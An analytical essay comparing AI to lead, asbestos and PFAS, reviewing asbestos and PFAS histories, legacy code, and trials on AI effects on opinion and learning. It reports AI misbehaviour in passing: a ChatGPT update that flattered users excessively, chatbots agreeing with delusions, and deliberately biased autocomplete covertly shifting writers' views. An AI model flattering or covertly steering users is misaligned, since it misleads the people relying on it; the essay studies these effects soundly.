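The best reply to Norton is that everyone at the 1925 conference already knew that lead was poisonous. Roman writers had described its effects, Benjamin Franklin had complained in 1786 about how slowly people acted on this knowledge, and Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois factories. The two sides disagreed only about whether small amounts were poisonous too. With AI, the dispute is about whether ordinary use does any harm at all.

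Henderson and Hamilton also had good reason to infer the effects of light exposure from those of heavy exposure. The same metal, lead, killed the men at Bayway and came out in the exhaust, and it went into the same organs. Norton reasons in a similar way, from users who lost touch with reality to users who think a little less for themselves. But these may not be a large and a small dose of the same thing. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened person's delusion and one that writes somebody's emails could do harm in unrelated ways, or only one of them could be harmful.

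The case for making the seller prove safety first was stronger for leaded petrol than it is for chatbots in general, because lead was a known poison, substitutes existed, and nobody could opt out. Requiring schoolchildren to use a chatbot is closer to the lead case, since they cannot refuse and the older way of teaching is still available.

Kehoe's rule is still not a good rule for AI. It failed because Ethyl never said what would count as harm and the government stopped looking for it. Both could happen with a product that nobody yet knows to be dangerous. A school system could avoid both mistakes if, before using chatbots, it named the skills it would test without AI, decided how large a fall in scores would make it stop, and chose testers whom the supplier does not pay.

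## Asbestos and PFAS: materials that were hard to remove once installed

The lead in children's blood fell within a few years after refiners took lead out of petrol, but asbestos stays where builders put it. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, yet White (2026) reports in *Is Britain covering up its asbestos death toll?* that millions of tonnes are still in the country's buildings, much of it deteriorating. PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, have spread through water and blood, where they are even harder to remove.

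### What asbestos was good for, and what it does in the lungs

Asbestos is a group of natural minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres do not burn, and they resist acids and keep heat in. Manufacturers wove them into fireproof cloth, mixed them into cement and brake linings, and used them in household appliances. Builders wrapped pipes in asbestos and sprayed it on steel beams to stop them buckling in a fire. People called it the "magic mineral", and Britain imported more than six million tonnes of it between the 1870s and the late 1990s.

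Cutting, drilling or breaking material that contains asbestos releases fibres too thin to see. The thinnest ones travel deep into the lungs. Immune cells there normally swallow and remove dust, but they cannot swallow a long fibre. They release inflammatory chemicals as they try, and more cells arrive and fail in the same way. The fibres' durability, which made asbestos useful in buildings, makes them dangerous in the body. Over the years, the inflammation scars the lung, a disease called asbestosis, and damages the DNA of nearby cells, which can lead to lung cancer. Some fibres reach the lining of the lung and cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year or so. At the same exposure, white asbestos (chrysotile) causes much less mesothelioma than the blue and brown kinds.

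### A century from the first warning to the ban

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. A commenter in Glyph's thread dated the first concerns about asbestos to 1907, nine years after her report. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died after fourteen years in an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray believed that factories had since improved their control of the dust. The committee left asbestos disease off its list of illnesses that deserved compensation.

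In 1930 government investigators reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined. The rules that followed required factories to control dust, which protected the people who made asbestos products but not those who installed them. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had tried to stop him publishing. Ten years later, Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson traced the histories of 76 Londoners with mesothelioma. For nine of them, the only known contact with asbestos was living with an asbestos worker, and for another eleven it was living within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

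British asbestos use nevertheless peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. The government banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 but allowed white asbestos for another fourteen years, on the theory that people could use it safely if they controlled the dust. This was responsible adoption, and it reduced the heaviest exposures in factories. But it depended on people knowing they were handling asbestos, and an electrician drilling into a thirty-year-old ceiling may not know it contains any.

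The United States took longer. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of that ban in 1991. In 2024 the EPA issued a narrower rule banning the remaining uses of white asbestos. The agency began to reconsider that rule in 2025 but dropped the reconsideration that July (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed every challenge to the rule because none of the challengers had shown that it injured them. The court did not decide whether the rule was valid (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*).

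Some challengers wanted a stricter rule. A firefighters' union cited figures showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court called its claim of increased risk conjecture. The steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. Judges can easily apply such tests to an injury that has already happened, but a worker who will fall ill in 2055 has no illness to show them yet. The 2024 rule also does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Gelman calls that asbestos unregulated, which is slightly too strong, since other federal rules cover schools and demolition.

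### Deaths and removal

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, estimates in *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* that asbestos kills about 5,000 people a year. This includes deaths from mesothelioma, which fell from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020 to 2,146 in 2024, so the decline may finally have begun. Most of the people who died had breathed in the fibres before 1980. In the United States, mesothelioma diagnoses and deaths continued to rise between 1990 and 2023, partly because the population grew and aged, according to AirQualityNews' *Mesothelioma deaths rise despite decades of asbestos controls*.

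Several experts told White that the true British toll could be more than four times the official one. Asbestos causes nearly all mesothelioma, so a large undercount would probably be in lung cancer, which looks the same whatever caused it. The HSE assumes one asbestos-related lung cancer for every mesothelioma. One study of British men found only about half as many, so the higher estimate needs strong evidence.

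Some of the people now falling ill never knowingly worked with asbestos. Valerie Brown, a cleaner at a college in Sheffield, died of mesothelioma at 63.

Since 2004 British law has required whoever is responsible for a workplace building to find any asbestos, record it and manage it. Nobody has to remove asbestos that is in good condition, because removal releases fibres. Contractors who remove it have to seal off the area, filter the air and bury the waste at special sites. At Jussieu, a university campus in Paris, removing the asbestos and renovating the buildings took about twenty years and cost roughly €1.8 billion. In 2022 a parliamentary committee asked the British government to remove asbestos from all non-domestic buildings, some 300,000 of them, within forty years, a deadline 63 years after Britain's ban. The government refused to set a deadline.

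The country is also still paying compensation for people's injuries. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Asbestos compensation injustice ended for bereaved families* (2026), the families of workers who died before claiming could receive the full award only from 31 October 2026.

### PFAS: early evidence, late disclosure

PFAS are a group of thousands of chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in chemistry. They repel water and grease, so manufacturers put them in raincoats, food packaging, non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Almost nothing in nature breaks them down completely, which is why people call them "forever chemicals".

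Toxicologists at DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, according to Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay by the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen. In 1981 DuPont learned from its supplier, 3M, that one of these chemicals, PFOA, had apparently caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont checked seven babies born to women at its West Virginia plant and found that two had eye defects. Seven births were too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but the result was a good reason to check more. DuPont dropped the study instead. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was in the local tap water but did not tell the people drinking it.

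They found out because a farmer with dying cattle hired a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who obtained the company's documents and sent them to the EPA in 2001. A later settlement paid for blood tests on about 69,000 people. By 2012 a panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

Nearly all Americans have PFAS in their blood. Levels of the two best-known types have fallen by more than 70% since about 2000, because manufacturers phased them out and the body slowly excretes them. Water suppliers will take longer to remove PFAS, and in 2023 3M agreed to pay American suppliers more than $10 billion. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*, a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld the EPA's listing of the two most common PFAS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for cleanup.

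### Who compares AI to these materials

In 2019, before chatbots were common, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos. He said that it turns up in places where nobody remembers installing it, and that people might regret it only once it was too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed, reported his narrower comparison about health care, where AI "done wrong" could do widespread harm that nobody notices at first. His example was image-analysis software from Google, which classified a picture of a cat as guacamole with complete confidence after MIT students changed a few pixels.

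Zittrain's worry about invisibility is partly out of date for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and by mid-2025 it included more than 1,200. No such list exists for the general-purpose chatbots that doctors and clerks use to write notes and letters, and a hospital manager may not know which documents were written with a chatbot.

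Bogen expects AI companies, like chemical companies, to collect evidence of harm that may not become public for years. She also distinguishes obvious harms from those that accumulate. A program that rejects a job applicant outright is easy to spot, but a program that ranks the same kinds of applicant slightly lower every time can do as much damage unnoticed.

Bogen's essay in Elicitation does not identify an AI company that has suppressed a finding like DuPont's. Outsiders can also test a ranking program by submitting matched applications, if they have access to it, whereas West Virginians could not taste PFOA. Bogen acknowledges that chemicals and radium stay the same, while developers keep changing their models. She adds that restricting programs that produce text raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not.

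In Third Bit's *Cognitive Pollution*, the programmer Greg Wilson uses asbestos to illustrate how long harm can take to appear. His brother cleaned up at a sawmill as a teenager and died of mesothelioma decades later. Wilson expects it to take years or decades to discover what chatbots built to hold people's attention have taught young men about women. He considers AI useful as well as harmful, and had just used Claude to write three small teaching programs in under two hours.

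Doctorow has used asbestos as a metaphor for two things. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Pluralistic, 2025), it stands for his scenario in which employers replace their staff with AI and the bubble then bursts. He predicts that "our descendants will be digging it out for generations". In *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (Pluralistic, January 2026), it stands for code that AI writes faster than anyone can check. He jokes that AI will create millions of jobs in "digital asbestos removal". His March essay in Pluralistic, the one that Glyph answered, does not mention asbestos.

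Doctorow can call AI a normal technology on the same page as the September warning because asbestos was a normal technology too. It had real uses, but builders put it in far more places than they needed to. Doctorow objects to AI that bosses install carelessly and in bulk. He exempts skilled programmers who choose to use it, and code that does one job once and connects to nothing else.

Real asbestos was harder to use safely, because even a skilled builder who installed it perfectly could endanger whoever later knocked the wall down. Doctorow's January argument also rests on a claim about the technology, not just on the behaviour of bosses. He says AI can write code but cannot take in enough context to do software engineering, which means planning for how a system will fail and how the world around it will change. Better models could make this claim false.

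### Withdrawing a model does not withdraw its output

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which asbestos manufacturers could not do with material already installed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. But when OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, that August, people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. A company also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

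Withdrawing an AI model completely would be like closing an asbestos factory. It would stop the model from producing anything new, but the code, documents and staffing decisions that people had already based on it would remain, and somebody would have to deal with each one separately.

### Code that nobody understands

Like old asbestos, old code can be harmless until somebody disturbs it. Doctorow describes location software that gave the centre of the United States whenever it could not locate a device. This mattered little until people began using such software to find stolen phones, and furious strangers, some of them armed, turned up at a house in Kansas. People wrote that code, so the problem is older than AI, but AI adds to it by producing more code, which its owners may understand less well.

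Replacing such code can be very expensive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, has rarely seen a team succeed in rewriting a bad system from scratch. The business still depends on the old system, so programmers have to keep changing it while others build its replacement, and they have little reason to work carefully on code that will soon be discarded. The programmer Zach Kehs, quoted by Willison, points out that code can keep getting worse, whereas a building collapses if people keep adding floors.

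Some evidence suggests that programmers are tidying up their code less. GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code, examined 211 million changed lines in a 2025 report. Moved lines, a sign that programmers were reorganising and reusing existing code, fell from about 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2024, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. AI assistants spread in those years, but GitClear could not show that they caused this, and duplicated code is only a rough sign of trouble. Companies have linked some outages to AI-written code, which is more direct evidence that such code can fail but does not show that it is hard to remove.

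AI may also make the clean-up easier. Coding agents now manage much larger rewrites than they did when Doctorow wrote that AI rewrites would add to the mess. They do best when a program has thorough tests, because the agent can then check that the new version behaves like the old one. But the agent cannot learn from the tests which old behaviour somebody still needs and which was a mistake. Wilson's teaching programs, which he only partly understands, are among the easiest to clean up. He regards them as experiments and can delete them, as long as nobody builds a course on them first.

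Companies could take a precaution similar to the British duty to record asbestos by noting which code an AI wrote, who checked it and what depends on it. This takes little effort if done from the start. Surveyors have had to take samples from walls to locate asbestos decades after it was installed.

### Records and reference works with machine errors

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other serious errors. The judges later explained that junior staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. Correcting the errors took little time or effort because lawyers in each case had a strong reason to read the ruling closely and could compare it with the documents it cited.

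People who could not speak Greenlandic filled the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia with machine translations, many of them nonsense. Its administrator deleted most of the articles, and in 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so editors can undo almost any change if they know it is wrong. But they cannot take the text back from developers who have already copied it to train translation software, which may then produce more bad Greenlandic.

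Errors in a record are hardest to correct when the original has been deleted. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using a transcription tool built on OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. The tool's maker, Nabla, deleted the recordings of consultations to protect patients' privacy. If a doctor misses an invented symptom when approving the note, nobody can later check it against what the patient said. Nobody knows how many such errors remain in patients' files. Keeping the recordings for a while would make correction possible but give patients less privacy.

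### Organisations that have lost their staff

So far, employers who regretted replacing people with AI have mostly been able to reverse the decision. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot. Calls increased, and in August the bank apologised and offered to keep the staff. The payments company Klarna had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, but in 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and started hiring people for customer service again. Both firms noticed the problem quickly and could still find people who knew how to answer customers' questions. A company that dismissed its only engineers for an old control system might not be able to find anyone else who understood it.

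Doctorow's larger scenario depends on more job losses than the evidence he cites supports. His September essay in Pluralistic mentions a University of Chicago paper that found no significant effect of AI on workers' pay or hours. He uses it to show that AI is overhyped, but it also suggests that employers had not yet replaced many people. In the same essay, he predicts that cheap processors and free models will survive the crash, so an employer who lost one AI supplier could probably switch to a cheaper system.

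There is more evidence for a slower version of his worry. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Other economists doubt that AI caused this, since hiring in technology fell for several reasons after 2022. If AI was the cause, employers will have trouble reversing the effect, because they can quickly rehire people they recently dismissed, but beginners they hire later will need years to gain experience.

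## AI for writing and learning: effects on opinion, skill and judgement

Most of the data that Glyph asked for come from experiments on writing and studying. Millions of people use chatbots for both, as the makers intend, and usually nothing goes visibly wrong. If ordinary use does hidden harm, it should show up here. Researchers can also run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a tool or do without it, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the tool.

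The results are easy to misread, because "harm to thinking" can mean several things. A driver who relies on a satnav may follow a wrong instruction down a closed road, drive around a new city for a year without learning its streets, or forget her way around a city she used to know. Only forgetting is a loss of ability. The wrong turns stop when she switches the satnav off, and she can still learn the new city if she starts paying attention.

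### How autocomplete changed people's opinions

Glyph's main evidence was Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. It covers two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University published in the journal *Science Advances* in March 2026.

In the first experiment that Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second group wrote with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. It suggested phrases of about 24 words as people typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group wrote unaided after reading a list of the AI's arguments.

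Everyone then rated their own opinion on a five-point scale, among unrelated questions that disguised the purpose. People who had written with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had less effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. These people were not a random sample, which weakens the comparison slightly, but they probably disagreed with the AI more than most to begin with, so the comparison is more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it.

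The second experiment was stronger because the researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view," and the AI suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the AI's, while people who wrote unaided did not.

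Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

The researchers asked for opinions soon after the writing and did not test whether the shift lasted. Mor Naaman, one of the team, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day and change votes, and the experiments tested neither. The team also deliberately biased the AI, so the results show how much influence a slanted writing aid could have, but not how slanted the ones in ordinary email programs are.

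Earlier work by some of the same people suggests how an AI's idea can influence writers even if they reject its words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) found a similar shift among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) then analysed 1,291 writing sessions on that subject and interviewed 19 writers while replaying what they had typed.

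The suggestions usually appeared after a writer had paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers then judged the AI's idea instead of looking for their own. Topics the AI suggested tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers still felt fully in control because they could change anything. Someone could therefore reject every phrase and still end up writing about the subject the AI had suggested. This explanation of the Cornell result is plausible but unproven, and Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not identify the psychological cause.

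Glyph was right that people can be poor judges of how a tool affects them. But changing one's mind is not an injury. The worry, raised by a reader of Glyph's thread, is that a few suppliers could push everyone's opinions in the same direction.

Since warnings failed, the remedy has to come mainly from suppliers and whoever supervises them. A researcher outside the company can check for this kind of bias fairly easily by typing the same opening words a few hundred times and counting how many suggestions favour each side. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI.

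### What people learn when AI helps them practise

In the best-known trial of AI in schools, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, ranks the trial among the strongest evidence available. Students who practised maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, with no detectable harm to their exam results.

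The students with the standard chatbot learned less from their practice than those who struggled through it, but did not lose any maths they already knew. A teacher who looked only at the chatbot group's practice work would have thought they were doing very well.

Professionals can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete solution. In a quiz immediately afterwards, taken without AI, this group scored 17% lower than the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells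 an AI coding assistant, so the company published evidence that was awkward for its own product.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment services and watch recordings of people's screens. Researchers studying leaded petrol ran out of unexposed children, and AI researchers may find it increasingly hard to keep a control group from using AI for even an hour.

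*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which the effect appeared within a quarter of an hour. In the first trial, Americans solved fraction problems online, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more problems.

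That gap was probably inflated because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with AI could pass this check by copying answers, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. A second experiment tested everyone without AI at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

These adults had learned fractions at school and are unlikely to have forgotten them in fifteen minutes, so the result probably doesn't reflect lost ability. The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group may have lost patience once they had to work out answers that the AI had been giving them. The researchers paid everyone the same however many problems they solved, so persisting earned them nothing extra. Liu and colleagues worry about the effects of months of such use, but their experiments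 cannot show those effects.

### When AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, mostly to have ideas explained. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points above a control group that averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could just about be due to chance.

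Some students with access to AI broke the rules during the first test, though none did a week later. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking could explain about a fifth of the gain on the first test. A bigger limitation is that nearly everyone spent the full time on the task, whereas a student at home who finishes an essay in ten minutes can go and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that AI will raise learning overall.

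Their experiment also gives some reason to doubt Glyph's rule that users' reports about AI deserve no trust. At the end, the researchers asked students how much AI had raised their scores, or would have. Students who had been allowed to use AI were more accurate. They guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while students who had not been allowed to use it guessed 25.5.

### Explaining the work or doing it

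Much of the disagreement between these trials is explained by what people asked the AI to do. Twelve of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the AI write or repair their code, and the groups they fell into averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and their groups averaged 65% or more. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while people who asked for hints solved 76%. At Middlebury, students who had AI do the writing handed in the highest-rated essays but had no advantage a week later. There were only about half a dozen of these students.

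All of these people chose how to use AI. Keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations, and they would probably have learned more anyway. Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of help provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, steering people away from ready-made answers raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a specially designed tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, students who received written advice on how to use AI pasted in fewer questions, but their exam results did not improve. Written advice had raised scores in one of the four successful experiments.

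More effort is not always better, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback that only asked reflective questions led to fewer revisions than feedback that told students what to change. Novices often did not know what to do with the questions. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and coached them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. The AI gave plenty of help, but people still did the practice themselves.

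On average, the trials do not show harm. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that tested people without AI and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But many of these experiments used specially designed tutors, whereas most students use an ordinary chatbot.

More enthusiastic summaries are less reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws in this research. A pooled figure means little if it mixes work that students did with AI and tests they took without it.

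### Weeks and years later

Few trials follow people for long. The longest follow-up in the trials Fan reviews is 45 days, in a study of 120 students by Barcaui (2025). Students who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower in a surprise test than those who studied in the traditional way. This is the best evidence so far that the difference can last, but it comes from one small trial and still concerns knowledge that students had failed to acquire.

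In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote short programs and, 48 hours later, took a quiz that asked them to recall a line of their own code. Of those who had used AI, 41% could not remember any, compared with 4% of the others. The AI group also did worse on the quiz as a whole, which matters more than the recall result because people seldom remember what they did not write and programmers rarely need to recite code.

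The evidence from logic puzzles is less certain. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study is more useful as a warning to teachers and managers, because people consistently scored higher with AI than they did alone a few minutes later.

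Records from ordinary courses cover far more students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from an online maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students finished word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, more quickly when unsupervised. Their results on these problems rose in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests. Later students may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. But students sped up only when unsupervised, which is what one would expect if many were using AI at home.

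Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and found a similar divide. Heavy reliance on AI was associated with smaller gains in skill among those who seemed to use it instead of practising, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice. Yao inferred these habits from the programmers' records on a practice website and did not assign anyone to either one.

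AI companies have records of millions of conversations with students but do not know what those students can do alone. Researchers can test that, but usually in groups of a thousand or fewer. Nobody has yet combined the scale of the companies' records with the rigour of a trial. Fan concludes that nobody can say whether AI is weakening skills across the population, and proposes linking consenting students' conversation records to independent tests.

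### Can experienced people lose a skill?

It would be more worrying if AI took away abilities that people already had. In the most frequently cited study on this question, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Their clinics had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

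A drop of that size, if real, could lead to more deaths. But Liu and colleagues point out that the evidence is only correlational. The doctors may have been busier in the later months or seen different kinds of patients without the AI. Even if reliance on AI was the cause, they may have been looking less carefully rather than losing the ability to recognise a growth. Nobody retested them after a longer period without AI. The program recognises images and does not generate text, so the study is about relying on machines in general. A trial that randomly took AI away from some doctors and tracked their results for months could settle much of this.

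The most famous study of AI and the mind is much less informative about lasting harm. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote, and most could not quote a sentence from their first essay minutes later. Both results are roughly what one would expect of people who had done less of the writing.

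Only the last session could reveal an after-effect of using ChatGPT. Eighteen people came back for it, and the nine who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it. They showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised writing unaided. But nine people are far too few to establish a general effect, and the researchers did not follow them after that. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe the findings as "brain rot" or "brain damage", because it had found neither.

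### Accepting wrong answers

People can also make worse decisions without losing any skill, because they trust an AI that is wrong. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but consultants who get used to a better model may check its answers less.

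In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 study, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from an AI that was biased towards one of the two options. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers also became more biased as the experiment went on.

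People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified made-up tissue samples with help from a fictitious AI that repeatedly made the same mistake. When they continued without it, they tended to make that mistake themselves. The volunteers were not doctors, and they had been working for minutes rather than years. It was also fairly sensible of them to learn from an apparent expert, and a good explanation might have corrected the false lesson. But a junior doctor who learned to read scans with a faulty program could also learn its mistakes, and might never get that explanation.

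### Schools

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI in September 2026, Education Week reported that month. New York City barred elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. New York had already blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but reversed the decision within months.

The districts had little evidence to go on. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 papers that could test cause and effect, none of which measured the effect on students in American schools. (K-12 is the American term for schooling up to about age eighteen.) By November, two months after the new restrictions, a later review with the same title (Stanford SCALE, 2026) counted 52 such papers, including five new ones on American students.

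Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the reviewers' collection, about 3%, could show whether AI had caused an effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Stanford SCALE warns that the findings may not apply to American schools in general.

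On this evidence, New York's decision to start with younger children is reasonable. They are still learning to read, write and calculate, which teachers can teach without a chatbot, and they cannot opt out of what a school requires. But a blanket ban excludes AI tutors that give hints as well as chatbots that write essays. The Turkish trial suggests that such tutors can help with practice without detectably lowering exam results, and a child with nobody at home to explain fractions might benefit most from one.

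A ban in school also does little about homework, and the harm in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* seems to have come from unsupervised work. Schools can respond without a ban by having students do more of their graded writing and problem-solving in class. Students could still use AI at home, but they would have a reason to learn from it. The districts could also make their bans more useful to everyone else by testing the same skills before and after, and comparing the results with those of similar districts that still allow AI.

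### The case for responsible use

Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* argues that writing did not ruin people's memory, calculators did not destroy mathematics, and computers did not make books obsolete, so schools should ask under what conditions AI helps. Like other arguments from technologies that turned out well, this one is weakened by leaving out those that did not. The calculator is a better example than it first appears, because many schools teach children arithmetic before letting them rely on one. Its history therefore supports rules about timing more than it supports immediate adoption.

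Fan doubts that the pattern will simply repeat. Earlier machines took over routine mental work, and schools responded by teaching more difficult work. Students now hand over difficult work as well. Anthropic analysed about 575,000 student conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that the tasks students delegated most often involved creating or analysing something. This does not show that they learned less, but it makes it harder to say what schools should teach next.

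The economist David Deming makes a stronger case, because he changed his mind after looking at the evidence. In January 2026 he argued that AI without guidelines or guardrails was bad for learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and had become somewhat more optimistic, as he explains in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026). He thinks students should restrain themselves so that they benefit from AI without letting it do everything, and compares them to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

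The best reply is that most people take an easy answer when one is available. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. Anthropic classified nearly half of its student conversations as ones where the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Written advice on how to use AI does not reliably help, since it raised test scores in one experiment but made no difference to exam results in another.

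Responsible use of AI in schools is a good policy if teachers and developers create conditions that do not rely on students' willpower, such as AI tutors that do not simply hand over answers or exams that students take without AI. Only telling students to think for themselves is unreliable.

### The case for refusal

Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, rejects the whole framework in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor had previously written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. In her view, AI still does not work as advertised, and people have become used to the false claims. She accepts that "normal" was meant as an answer to people who predict that AI will destroy humanity, but she thinks the word also makes AI sound like the next step in a march of progress, to which everyone has to adjust.

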